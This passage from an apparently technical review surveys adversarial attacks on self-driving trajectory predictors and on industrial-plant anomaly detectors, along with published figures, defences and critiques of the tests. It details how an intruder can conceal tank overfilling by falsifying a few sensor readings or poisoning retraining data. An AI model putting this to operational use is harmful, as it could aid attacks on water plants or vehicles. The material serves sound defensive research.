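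Each altered position must be within 1 metre of the original. Lanes in the data are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7, so a car in the middle of its lane can shift by 1 metre without leaving it. The car's speed, its acceleration along and across the path, and the rate at which each acceleration changes must also stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the test data. If a trial change breaks a limit, the software shrinks the whole change until it meets every limit. On the Apolloscape data, for example, the limit on sideways acceleration is 1.9 m/s², so the software would halve a change that required 3.8 m/s² from a car driving straight.

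Zhang and colleagues ran a white-box version of the search, using projected gradient descent with 100 iterations, and a black-box version, using particle swarm optimisation. The black-box version keeps ten candidate changes and moves each partly towards the best ones found so far, so it uses the predictor's forecasts but no gradients. They tested three predictors (FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++, the last with and without a street map) on 100 scenarios from each of Apolloscape, NGSIM and nuScenes.

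When the white-box attacker had to spoil only one forecast, the average displacement error (ADE) rose by a mean of 167 per cent, and 62.2 per cent of attacks moved the forecast by more than half a lane width (1.85 metres). That share appears to include lengthwise deviations, which averaged 3.84 metres, compared with 2.03 metres for sideways deviations. A forecast that is wrong only lengthwise still keeps the car in its lane, so the share of attacks that faked a lane change is probably lower.

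Individual results also varied widely around the average. The ADE of GRIP++ on NGSIM rose by about a quarter, from 7.29 to 9.24 metres, while that of Trajectron++ on Apolloscape more than quintupled, from 1.31 to 7.11. The same increase in metres is a smaller percentage for a predictor that was inaccurate to begin with, but the ranking of the models can change in metres too. On Apolloscape, FQA had a larger error than Trajectron++ on normal paths (2.37 metres against 1.31) but a smaller one under attack (5.64 against 7.11). Zhang and colleagues explain that FQA relies mostly on the last two positions, so changes to the earlier ones have little effect. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that models that choose a car's own path also differed markedly in robustness, despite comparable normal accuracy at real intersections.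 A developer therefore can't pick the more robust of two predictors by comparing their benchmark scores.

On Apolloscape, the search without gradients did about as well as the gradient-based search, though it needed larger changes to the path. Each history in that dataset has six positions, so the attacker chooses only 12 numbers, and a search with ten candidates can cover that space quickly. Keeping a predictor's internals secret therefore gives little protection against someone who can run a copy of it.

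### When the error has to last

A single bad forecast might cause no more than a touch of the brakes, since the next one replaces it half a second later. To affect the car for longer, the attacker has to spoil several forecasts in a row with one continuous path. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference on Apolloscape, which has two forecasts a second:

| Apolloscape, white-box attack | One forecast | All forecasts for 3 seconds |
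|---|---|---|
| Rise in ADE | 239% | 142% |
| Average sideways deviation | 2.49 m | 0.95 m |
| Average lengthwise deviation | 6.31 m | 1.55 m |
| Deviations above 1.85 m | 53.6% | 22% |

The attack is weaker over three seconds than against a single forecast because a position that makes one forecast worse may make the next one better, and the attacker can't choose it again for each forecast. The three-second figures are closer to what a driver could achieve on the road, but most later papers quote the figures for one forecast.

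Even the weaker attack can change what the car does. In one scene, another car drove alongside the self-driving car, and the search could shift the other car by at most half a metre over three seconds. The forecast's average deviation towards the self-driving car's lane rose from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. Zhang and colleagues applied the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, and calculated that the self-driving car would brake at 12 m/s² to let the other car in. Ordinary tyres can't brake a car that hard, so in practice it would brake as hard as it could. The deviation was well below the researchers' threshold of half a lane width, so some dangerous errors fall below that threshold. They also made Apollo 6.0, running in a simulator, falsely predict a lane change, and the simulated car braked.

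In another scene, the search found movements that hid a real lane change instead of faking one. The self-driving car recognised the manoeuvre 2.5 seconds late, whereas the example requirement allows a delay of 100 milliseconds.

The attacker in these tests knows more than a real driver would, because the search uses the recorded positions of every other road user during the attack. A driver would have to guess these in advance. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 75 scenes with guessed positions and found errors 95 per cent as large as with the recorded ones. Removing half or all of the other road users made no clear difference either, which suggests that the forecast depends mainly on the attacker's own path.

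An attacking driver may also have to prepare the attack on a different predictor from the one in the target car. When Zhang and colleagues tested paths altered to fool one model on another, about 90 per cent still increased the error, but often by much less. Paths made for FQA or GRIP++ produced errors on Trajectron++ only about 16 per cent as large as on the original model. This ratio includes the error that Trajectron++ makes anyway, so the attack itself added little. Paths made for Trajectron++ kept 65 per cent of their effect on FQA. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) cites later evidence that attacks transfer remarkably well between models trained on similar data. Keeping a model secret is therefore a weak defence if its maker trained it on a public dataset.

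### Paths that a car can drive

A search that may use any acceleration close to those recorded in a dataset can produce movements that no car could make. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *AdvDO* that the largest acceleration in nuScenes is above 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. The recorded positions contain tracking errors, and calculating acceleration from positions half a second apart magnifies these errors.

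Their solution is to alter what the driver does instead of where the car is. A simple vehicle model describes how the acceleration $a$ and the curvature of the path $\kappa$ (one divided by the turning radius) change the speed $v$, the heading $\theta$ and the position $(x, y)$ over time:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = v\kappa, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = v\sin\theta$$

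At 10 m/s, a curvature of 0.01 per metre turns the heading by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in one second and requires a sideways acceleration of $v^2\kappa = 1$ m/s², which any car can supply. The software applies these equations in short, differentiable time steps, so the search can calculate how a small change in steering or acceleration affects the forecast's error and follow the gradient. Because recorded positions are sparse, the method first reconstructs a dense, drivable path through them, then alters the controls along that path. Penalties keep the new path within about a metre of the old one and away from other cars.

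Cao, Xiao and colleagues compared this attack with the earlier search on 150 nuScenes scenes. The predictor was AgentFormer, a transformer in which each road user's past can directly affect the forecasts for all the others. Its normal ADE was 1.83 metres. The original search raised this to 2.34 metres, but about 10 per cent of its paths broke the limits on curvature. With corrected limits, the same search raised it only to 1.88 metres, while the new attack reached 3.39 metres without breaking the limits. The earlier search had therefore relied partly on impossible paths, but AgentFormer was also vulnerable to possible ones. Five licensed drivers looked at 50 of the new paths and on average judged that about two broke traffic rules.

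The attacker's path can also affect the forecast for a third car. The effect was much smaller in this test, with an ADE of 2.03 metres for the other road users on AgentFormer. But a planner may rely on one of those forecasts when deciding whether to pull out, and the example requirement applies only to the forecast for the attacker's own car.

### A future that the driver can still reach

All of these figures come from comparing the forecast with the path in the original recording. After an attack, this comparison can be wrong even if every altered position is drivable. If the altered history leaves a car pointing 3 degrees further left than in the recording, then at 10 m/s a forecast that continues in this direction will be about 3 metres left of the recorded path after six seconds, which the test counts as an error. But a driver whose car really was pointing that way might well continue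 to the left, and then the forecast would be right.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues ran two versions of their attack. In the version that reached 3.39 metres, only the start of the altered history had to match the recording. The second version also fixed the car's state at the moment of the forecast, so the recorded future remained as easy to reach as before. The ADE then rose only from 1.83 to 2.23 metres, an increase of 22 per cent instead of 85. Fixing the last state also leaves the attacker less freedom, so false errors don't explain the whole gap, but it gives some idea of how much the choice of constraint matters.

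Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) used a search that alters a driver's controls both before and after the forecast. It accepts a changed history only if it can be followed by a drivable future that stays within 0.9 metres of the recorded route, so a driver who was turning left in the recording must still be able to turn left. They tested Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made in a driving simulator, in front of or behind an oncoming self-driving car. The predictor received 1.2 seconds of history and forecast the next 1.2 seconds.

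| Attack aimed at the ADE | ADE | Average acceleration in the history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Search by Zhang and colleagues | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Drivable history | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Drivable history and reachable future | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

Most of the apparent vulnerability disappeared under realistic limits, though the error still doubled. The second row makes the older method look worse than it is because, as Schumann and colleagues acknowledge, their data include several collisions with extreme accelerations, which loosened the limits that the older search takes from the data. On nuScenes, only about a tenth of its paths broke the limits on curvature. The last two errors are small partly because the forecast is short, so a wrong heading has little time to carry it away from the true path. The table therefore shows how much the limits matter but does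 not give a typical error for a car on the road.

To test the example requirement, the tester should compare the forecast with the attacker's next movements and include those movements in the search. The requirement already specifies this comparison, since it refers to how close the other car "actually comes".

### Attackers with less access, and false positions

The attacks so far use gradients or the forecast positions. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) relies only on whether the forecast was wrong by more than a chosen amount. It starts with an altered path that causes such an error and moves it back towards the original, keeping only steps that still cause the error, to find a small change that works. With 1,000 queries per scenario, the attack made a car falsely appear to turn, speed up or slow down in 41 to 81 per cent of cases on GRIP++ and Trajectron++. In tests that aimed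 only to increase the error, the altered paths differed from the originals by 0.12 to 0.45 metres on the researchers' measure. An altered path counted as a success only if it also passed a check against a vehicle model.

Li and colleagues also report that the ADE grew by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2. We can learn little about the predictors from this figure, because the search stops when the error is close to the tester's chosen threshold. A higher threshold would have produced a higher factor. The success rate and the size of the change are more informative. On nuScenes, the success rate against Trajectron++ fell from 78 to 41 per cent when the predictor also had a map, probably because an attacker can't alter the map by driving.

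The researchers present this kind of access as realistic, but their yes-or-no answer comes from comparing the forecast with what the recording shows happened next, and a driver on the road can't see either. A driver can see brake lights at best, and can't repeat the same scene a thousand times. The attack would be practical for someone who owned the same model of car or had its software on a test bench, but that person could probably see the forecasts as well.

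The limits on what a car can do don't constrain an attacker who can feed the predictor false positions. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that give the predictor a false history by causing errors in the software that interprets LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The highest collision rate they report is 63 per cent, and they also report other hazardous responses. Although the title refers to a physical-world attack, that rate comes from an evaluation on a public driving dataset.

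*Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 follow-up, notes that single-point attacks are brief and can be removed by filters, and proposes a longer-lasting version. The vehicle models above would suit such a filter. If a track implies an acceleration of 49 m/s², the tracking software can reject or correct it before the predictor receives it. Schumann and colleagues expect simple filters to catch most of the impossible paths in earlier studies. These filters wouldn't catch a physically plausible false track, so a safety case that relies on vehicle limits also needs evidence that the positions are genuine.

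### Hardening the predictor

Normal paths are mostly smooth, while the paths in the first study often changed acceleration. Zhang and colleagues based all their defences on this difference. In data augmentation, they added random changes to half of the training paths, within the same limits as the attack. In path smoothing, they replaced each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. A sideways jump of 0.30 metres in one position becomes a shift of 0.10 metres in each of three positions. The newest position has no later neighbour, so the smoother must leave it as it is or wait for the next measurement, which takes half a second at Apolloscape's rate.

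Using both methods during training reduced the error under attack by 26 per cent but increased the error on normal paths by 11 per cent. In the scene with the false lane change, the deviation fell from 1.27 to 0.91 metres and the braking from 12 to 6 m/s². Both are still far above the example requirement's limits of 0.2 metres and 3 m/s². The defence did not help in the scene with the hidden lane change, because the attacker's path there was already smooth.

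Smoothing can also be added to an existing predictor without retraining, but this reduced the error under attack by 13 per cent and raised the error on normal paths by 28 per cent. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried smoothing only suspicious paths, which they detected by how much the acceleration varied. The detector caught 88 per cent of adversarial paths and wrongly flagged 27 per cent of normal ones. Using it reduced the error under attack by 12 per cent and raised the error on normal paths by only 6 per cent. The false positives are tolerable here because flagged paths are only smoothed, but they would not be if the detector triggered a fallback. If one car in 10,000 were driven by an attacker, the detector would flag about 2,700 innocent cars for every attacker.

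Adversarial training uses the attack itself to produce training examples. For parameters $\theta$, inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

At every training step, the inner search finds a change that gives the current model a large error, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce that error. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, since each example needs its own search. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues trained AgentFormer this way and reduced its attacked ADE from 3.39 to 2.54 metres. On normal data, the miss rate (the share of forecasts that go wrong by more than a set distance) rose from 28.2 to 35.1 per cent. When they trained on the older search's impossible paths instead, the model did worse both against attacks using possible paths (2.81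 metres) and on normal data (37.8 per cent).

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to reduce the cost. Their method, RobustTraj, trains on normal and attacked paths together and penalises the network if an attack changes its internal summary of the scene. It also adds varied, drivable paths generated with a vehicle model. They compared it with the earlier defences on AgentFormer:

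| Defence | Normal ADE | Attacked, up to 0.5 m | Attacked, up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 m | 5.09 m | 8.57 m |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 m | 3.81 m | 6.81 m |
| Augmentation and smoothing in training | 2.17 m | 4.14 m | 6.62 m |
| Detection, then smoothing | 2.08 m | 4.45 m | 7.59 m |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 m | 2.73 m | 2.86 m |

(The figures for error without an attack are for the models trained or tuned for the 0.5-metre attack.) RobustTraj reduced error under the 0.5-metre attack by 46 per cent and increased error without an attack by about 3 per cent. When a planner was attached, attacks led to ten collisions with the undefended predictor and none with the hardened one.

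However, the attack in this comparison limits only how far each position may move, not acceleration. That helps to explain why the undefended AgentFormer reached 8.57 metres here, against 3.39 under the drivable attack with a similar distance limit, though the studies differ in other ways and the figures are only roughly comparable. Some of the 46 per cent is probably protection against paths that no car could follow, so the 25 per cent reduction in *AdvDO* may be a better guide to the benefit on the road.

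Few other defences have been tested on predictors. One averages the forecasts from many randomly disturbed copies of the motion history, and it can also provide a statistical certificate of robustness.

### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

A defence can make one attack method fail without making the predictor more robust. Suppose a developer rounds every position to the nearest 10 centimetres before it reaches the network. A tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent finds nothing. The predictor would appear almost perfectly robust, yet a driver who moves 10 centimetres still changes the forecast. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then check the result with the rounding in place. An attack designed around a known defence is called an adaptive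 attack.

Randomness in the model can also weaken an attack. AgentFormer generates its candidate paths from random numbers, so the gradient differs from one draw to the next. Cao, Xu and colleagues replaced the random draw with its most likely value during the search. This made the attack stronger, and they then used it for training as well. A tester who had kept the random draws would have overestimated the robustness of the undefended model.

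Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of their defences and included the smoothing in the gradient calculation. Cao, Xu and colleagues still describe those defences as less effective against adaptive attacks, but by their own figures, augmentation and smoothing together reduced prediction error under attack by 19 per cent at 0.5 metres and 23 per cent at 1 metre. The reduction in the original study was 26 per cent, with a smaller loss of accuracy on normal data. A detector is more vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Its yes-or-no answer has no useful gradient, but an attacker who knows that it measures variation in acceleration can limit that variation in the search, just as the search already limits speed. A detection rate of 88 per cent should not be expected to hold against such an attacker.

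Two checks help to show whether an attack did little damage because the search was poor or because the predictor is robust. First, a search that uses gradients should find errors at least as large as one that doesn't. On the undefended predictors in the first study, the two did about equally well, so hidden gradients were probably not a problem there. Second, the error should rise as the limits on the attack widen. RobustTraj's error hardly rises between 0.5 and 1 metre, which could reflect real robustness or a search that got stuck. A strong search without gradients would help to tell which.

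### What a displacement error leaves out

When a predictor returns several candidate paths, the result of an attack test can depend on which paths are scored. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues score only the most probable path. An attack might reduce the predicted probability that a car will stay in its lane from 95 to 60 per cent, and raise the probability that it will move over from 5 to 40 per cent. The most probable path is the same, so the measured error is zero, but a cautious planner would now brake. If the probabilities instead go from 55 and 45 to 45 and 55, the measured error jumps by a whole lane width, although a cautious planner would have braked in either case. Cao, Xu and colleagues score the best of five paths, which can hide an attack completely if one of the five remains accurate. A test for the example requirement should use the same paths as the planner, with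 their probabilities.

An attack can also be dangerous without increasing the prediction error. Schumann and colleagues searched for paths that lead to a collision while the forecast continues to show none. At least 70 per cent of the resulting paths were on a collision course. In the version with drivable controls, the average displacement error (ADE) was between 0.105 and 0.123 metres, about the same as without an attack, so a test based on displacement error would have missed the danger. The driver's past positions changed by at most 5 to 7 centimetres, so much of the danger must come from what the driver does after the forecast, which no predictor could reliably foresee from past positions. The result is perhaps better evidence of how much room a planner should leave than of a flaw in the predictor.

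Adding a planner gives a more direct measure of harm. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues tested two planners with the attacked predictor. When the car followed one six-second plan without correction, a planner that keeps to the middle of the lane collided in 26 of 150 scenes, and a more flexible one collided in 10. Replanning every half second cut the collisions to 12 and 7, even though the attacker was spoiling successive forecasts. The other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not brake or swerve, so some of these collisions might not happen among real drivers. *AdvDO* also gives no collision count for the same scenes without an attack, so it is hard to tell how many collisions the attack caused.

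The models in these tests are also old. FQA, GRIP++, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer date from 2019 to 2021, and Li and colleagues were still testing two of them in 2026. Newer predictors such as SHARP use attention across road users and lane segments, and the older results give conflicting evidence about the robustness of such designs. Maps made Trajectron++ harder to attack, but Cao, Xiao and colleagues suggest that direct connections between road users may have made AgentFormer easier to attack. A developer can't infer a current predictor's robustness from these studies and has to run the search on the model that will be in the car.

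## Testing a plant's anomaly detector against falsified readings

An intruder who wants to hide an overfilling tank from an anomaly detector needs false readings that the detector can reproduce or forecast well. The example requirement for the water plant allows the intruder to replace up to three readings from one PLC. Published tests on BATADAL, WADI and SWaT suggest that three can be enough, depending on which readings are replaced and how the detector combines them.

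### Readings that have to agree

Readings from a plant have to agree with one another, whereas an image is still a possible image after an attacker changes each pixel slightly. Suppose 30 litres a second flow into the example tank and 20 flow out, so that its level rises by 3 centimetres a minute. If an intruder reports a steady level, after ten minutes the flow readings imply a level 30 centimetres higher than the reported one. On a sensor with a range of 5 metres, this is a scaled error of 0.06.

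The number of sensors in the score can decide whether this error raises an alarm. Suppose that every other sensor has an ordinary error of 0.01 and that the threshold for the mean squared error is 0.0002. With three sensors and with 82, the scores are

$$\frac{0.06^2 + 2 \times 0.01^2}{3} \approx 0.0013 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.06^2 + 81 \times 0.01^2}{82} \approx 0.00014$$

The small detector raises an alarm, but the large one does not, because 81 ordinary readings dilute the inconsistent one. A detector with a separate threshold for each sensor avoids this problem and also shows the operator which sensor is inconsistent. But it can raise a false alarm on any of its 82 sensors at every step.

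The intruder could also falsify the inflow reading to match the steady level. But the pump's status, the pressure behind it and the supply tank's level might then all disagree with the falsified inflow. Hiding one false reading can therefore require falsifying several more, which is why researchers measure these attacks by how many sensors the attacker must falsify.

An intruder can also exploit the links between sensors, because the detector predicts each sensor's reading partly from the others. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020) describe an attack on a SWaT tank that set off alarms on four sensors. Falsifying a single tank level silenced all four alarms, because the false level changed the detector's forecasts for the other three sensors so that their true readings no longer looked unusual.

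### How many sensors an intruder needs

Erba and colleagues varied what the intruder knows and how many readings the intruder controls. Their best-informed intruder knows the autoencoder and its threshold, and searches for readings that bring the anomaly score below that threshold. A less informed intruder knows only that the plant uses deep learning, and uses a separate network trained on normal readings. The simplest attack replays readings from an earlier day. On WADI, the detector's recall before any concealment was 0.68.

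| Readings controlled (WADI) | Replay | Detector unknown | Detector known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Those of one PLC | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

In the study's best-known result, falsifying only 4 of the 82 readings reduced the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. This assumes that the intruder happens to control the most useful sensors for each attack. An intruder who takes over one PLC can falsify only the readings from sensors that report to it, but with full knowledge of the detector, this intruder also reduced recall to 0.12. Without that knowledge, and able to read only that PLC's data, the intruder reduced recall to 0.45.

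Replaying old data works very well when the intruder controls every reading, because the replayed values agree with one another. When the intruder controls only some readings, the replayed values can conflict with the live ones. On BATADAL, replaying 25 of the 43 readings raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94, making the detector more likely to raise an alarm. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the intruder controls about 95 per cent of the readings, but their own figures don't fully support such a general rule. Replaying four well-chosen readings on WADI cut recall to 0.44, and replaying the readings of one PLC on BATADAL cut it from 0.60 to 0.36. Perhaps that PLC's sensors were closely linked to one another and only loosely to the rest. A plant's owner should therefore test replay for each PLC separately.

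Zizzo and colleagues set the intruder a harder task. Their detector, an LSTM, forecasts the next reading of each SWaT sensor and adds up that sensor's recent forecast errors. The intruder succeeds in hiding the attack only if every sensor's total stays within its own threshold throughout. However, they assume the intruder knows the detector completely and can predict how the plant will behave during the attack, apart from sensor noise.

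| SWaT, LSTM detector | 12 sensors | 26 sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected before concealment | 24 of 34 | 29 of 34 |
| Of these, attacks hidden | 23 | 27 |
| Average number of readings falsified | 2.87 | 3.74 |

The number of false readings needed to hide an attack varied widely. With 12 sensors, an attack that had raised alarms on fewer than six of them took 1.4 false readings on average, while one that had raised alarms on six or more took 5.63. An intruder limited to three readings could therefore hide many local manipulations but few that disturb half the plant. Replay again did much worse, needing an average of 10.26 of the 26 readings, and it hid only two attacks when the intruder controlled just the 12 sensors.

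### A target that moves

A detector that forecasts readings is harder to attack than one that only reproduces its input, because each false reading also affects later forecasts. Suppose a detector forecasts the next level by assuming the last change will repeat, and the true readings are 1.00, 1.00, 1.30 and 1.60 metres. The rise to 1.30 causes an error of 0.30, but the next forecast is 1.60, which is correct. If an intruder replaces 1.30 with 1.00, the first error disappears, but the next forecast becomes 1.00 and the true reading of 1.60 causes an error of 0.60. The intruder must either keep falsifying the level or accept a larger error than the one they removed.

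This also makes the detector harder to test. The gradient gives a direction that reduces the error against the current readings, but some of those readings change as soon as the tester takes a step. Zizzo and colleagues found cases in which a step along the gradient reduced the error against the old readings but increased it against the new ones, and in one case the opposite direction would have been better. A tester who uses the fixed step of ordinary projected gradient descent could therefore miss every successful attack and wrongly conclude that the detector is robust. The tester has to check each step against the updated readings.

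### Other detectors and a running plant

An intruder can sometimes evade a detector without having a copy of it. Erba and colleagues prepared false readings for BATADAL without using any detector, then tested them on an LSTM and on a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the readings. With all 43 readings under the intruder's control, the LSTM's recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 and the convolutional network's from 0.67 to 0.18. With ten readings under the intruder's control, recall fell to 0.29 for the LSTM and 0.38 for the convolutional network. The detectors had all learned the same physical process, so they tended to classify the same readings as normal.

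False readings tailored to one detector are less likely to fool another. Zizzo and colleagues trained a second LSTM with the same design and data, and tested it on the readings that had fooled the first. With 12 sensors, 18 of the 23 attacks hidden from the first detector also went undetected by the second. With 26 sensors and actuators, only 15 of 27 did. Many of the attacks that failed had kept the error just below the first detector's thresholds, so a small difference in the second detector exposed them.

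Erba and colleagues also ran their detector live on the WADI testbed, where it read 62 sensors every 10 seconds. They manipulated the plant in five ways for between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector detected four of the five manipulations without concealment and none with it. The less informed intruder's neural network needed about 5 milliseconds to produce each set of readings, far less than the time between measurements. The researchers assumed that the intruder controlled every sensor, and they simulated the falsification instead of carrying it out in the plant's network. The test therefore shows that an intruder can calculate false readings fast enough, but not that falsifying a few sensors is sufficient in a running plant.

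In the same trial, the detector also raised two false alarms, each lasting 10 minutes, during seven hours of normal operation. At that rate it would raise 48 a week, while the example requirement permits one.

### Detectors that check both space and time

Falsified readings can also fool detectors that are not neural networks. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four such detectors that had been presented at leading security conferences. Their attacker knows neither the detector nor the physics of the plant, and replaces sensor readings with a constant average value, random noise with the sensor's usual mean and spread, or a replay of earlier readings.

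| Detector | No concealment | Constant value | Random noise | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of one tank level | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Forecast of one pressure | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Rules learned from 43 readings | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Three sensors at two times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The figures are recall when the intruder controls every reading that the detector uses. The success of constant values is surprising, since a human operator would probably notice a plant in which nothing moves. The third detector missed them because many of its rules describe what should follow a change, and these rules never apply if no reading changes. Controlling 4 of the 43 readings was enough to reduce its recall to about 0.01.

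The detector in the last row is a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between normal and abnormal cases. Its input combines readings from three sensors, each taken at two times 100 steps apart. Erba and Tippenhauer removed these features in turn to find out why the detector resisted false readings. When it used readings from only one time, constant values reduced its recall to zero. When it used two times but only one sensor, all three kinds of false reading did. A version trained only on normal data remained robust, so the protection came from checking the sensors against one another and over time, not from training on attacks.

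The detector's resistance also depended on how many readings remained genuine. Recall was 0.96 when the intruder replayed one of the three sensors, 0.77 with two and zero with all three. The plant was simulated and had only three sensors, and the detector had perfect recall before any readings were replayed. Erba and Tippenhauer did not test intruders who search for weaknesses in the classifier, so they showed resistance only to simple falsification.

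### Contaminating the training data

Plants change over time, so engineers often retrain a detector on recent readings. An intruder who falsifies those readings can change what the detector learns as normal. Suppose the detector accepts a level within 10 centimetres of its prediction, and each retraining moves that prediction 5 centimetres towards the recent readings. After 20 retrainings, the prediction could have shifted by a metre without triggering an alarm.

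Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested autoencoder detectors against an intruder who controls one sensor and feeds its false value to both the PLC and the detector. The plant retrains the detector only on readings that raised no alarm, so the poisoned readings must not raise one. The intruder succeeds if the retrained detector misses one particular attack but still works correctly on normal data. The researchers assumed that the intruder knows the detector and its retraining schedule.

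The researchers simulated seven attacks from SWaT, each on a detector that monitored only three or four sensors and actuators. The simpler of their two methods hid all seven when the detector processed two readings at a time, and needed between 1 and 11 contaminated samples. When the detector processed 30 readings at a time, the method hid six attacks and needed 5 to 39 samples. The more elaborate method hid four. Lengthening the window from 1 reading to 30 only slightly lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged readings that are real attacks, from 0.846 to 0.828.

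Halving the tests' standard threshold of a fifth of the sensor's range made many contamination attempts fail. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could be as low as a twentieth of the range without causing false alarms on SWaT, so a carefully tuned detector would probably resist contamination better than their main results suggest. Combining two detectors with different window lengths also helped. On artificial wave signals, hiding a false change of half the signal's range took 8 contaminated samples for one detector and 5 for the other, but hiding it from both took 62, more than six times the amount of original training data.

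All of these tests used recorded or artificial data. In a real plant, the PLC would react to the false values during the months of contamination, and other sensors would show the effects. The experiments don't show whether this would expose the intruder or train the detector to treat those effects as normal too. Plant owners can keep recordings of past attacks and check that every retrained detector still raises an alarm on them. This check would miss contamination aimed at an attack not among the recordings.

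### Rules and training on altered readings

Many plants already have simple rules that compare sensors with actuators. On SWaT, for example, the inlet valve must be open within 12 seconds of the tank level falling to 500 millimetres. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested how much such rules add to an LSTM detector. The rules caught 88.12 per cent of the altered readings. One rule made 71.28 per cent of these detections, and seven rules detected nothing.

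The researchers then adapted the attack to the rules. Their intruder doesn't know the rules but can test altered readings and learn whether they pass, and the readings found this way passed every rule. This result assumes that the intruder can fail repeatedly without consequences, but in a running plant each failure could raise an alarm. The rules are therefore more useful than the result implies, unless the intruder can test readings on a copy of the checker.

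Jia and colleagues also report that their attack reduced the detector's accuracy on SWaT from 89.40 to 28.84 per cent. Most of this fall came from false alarms, which were one of the attack's aims and can lead operators to ignore a detector. Precision (the share of flagged readings that are real attacks) fell from 0.96 to 0.12, while recall (the share of attack readings that are flagged) barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.84. Altering the sensor values by just 1 per cent hid more attacks, reducing recall to 0.53.

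Even these figures are hard to compare, because the labels changed along with the data. Jia and colleagues count a reading as attacked if it lies outside the plant's acceptable limits, and they apply this test again after altering the readings. If $p$ is the share of readings labelled as attacked, $P$ the precision and $R$ the recall, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - p\left[(1-R) + R\,\frac{1-P}{P}\right]$$

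Solving this for $p$ with the published figures gives about 60 per cent before the attack and 11 per cent after. A test of concealment should keep the original labels, since falsifying a reading doesn't change what is happening in the tank.

Adversarial training is difficult to apply to most of these detectors. It needs altered examples of attacks and, as Erba and colleagues observe, a detector trained only on normal operation has no attacks to alter. Jia and colleagues instead trained separate classifiers to distinguish altered readings from genuine ones. On SWaT, neither a neural network nor a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did better than guessing on 1 per cent changes to sensor readings when trained on 10 per cent changes. When trained on 1 per cent changes, the forest recognised all four kinds of alteration with about 99 per cent accuracy, while the neural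 network's accuracy ranged from 78 to 99 per cent.

This suggests training on the smallest alterations the intruder might use. However, the same attack method produced the training and test examples, and nobody adapted the attack to the random forest. Half of the test readings were altered, but nearly all readings in a plant would be genuine, so false alarms could easily outnumber real detections.

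### Genuine readings that the intruder cannot change

Authentication attaches a code to each reading so that the receiver can check who sent it and whether anyone altered it on the way. Erba and colleagues say that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually prevent their attack, with some disruption to normal operations, but they did not measure either effect. Authentication would not help if the sensor itself produced the false value, or if the intruder altered the data after the receiver had checked the code.

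In their tests on WADI, an intruder who controlled only the two most useful readings for each attack still reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.25. Authenticating 80 of the 82 sensors could therefore leave a plant exposed if the remaining two were the ones an intruder needed. An engineer can repeat the attack with different groups of sensors protected to find which ones the intruder needs most, and authenticate those first.

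The difficulty of an attack also depends on whether the PLC and the detector receive the same data. In the tests by Erba and colleagues and by Zizzo and colleagues, the PLC receives true readings and the detector false ones, so the intruder can damage the plant and use the false readings only to hide it. If both receive the same data, the same false readings have to cause the damage and hide it. Zizzo and colleagues report that an earlier study by Kravchik and Shabtai looked for such an attack on an autoencoder and found no effective one, although the intruder had complete knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future states. An intruder in this position could instead contaminate the training data. A plant could also compare the PLC's own record with the copy that reaches the detector, and any difference would expose an intruder between the two.

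Additional sensors help only if they respond to the same event and the intruder can't reach them. With a downstream flow meter on another PLC, the intruder would have to make the false readings consistent with a genuine one that depends on the tank. The SWaT results support placing sensors this way, since attacks visible on many sensors took about four times as many false readings to hide.

### How tests make detectors look better

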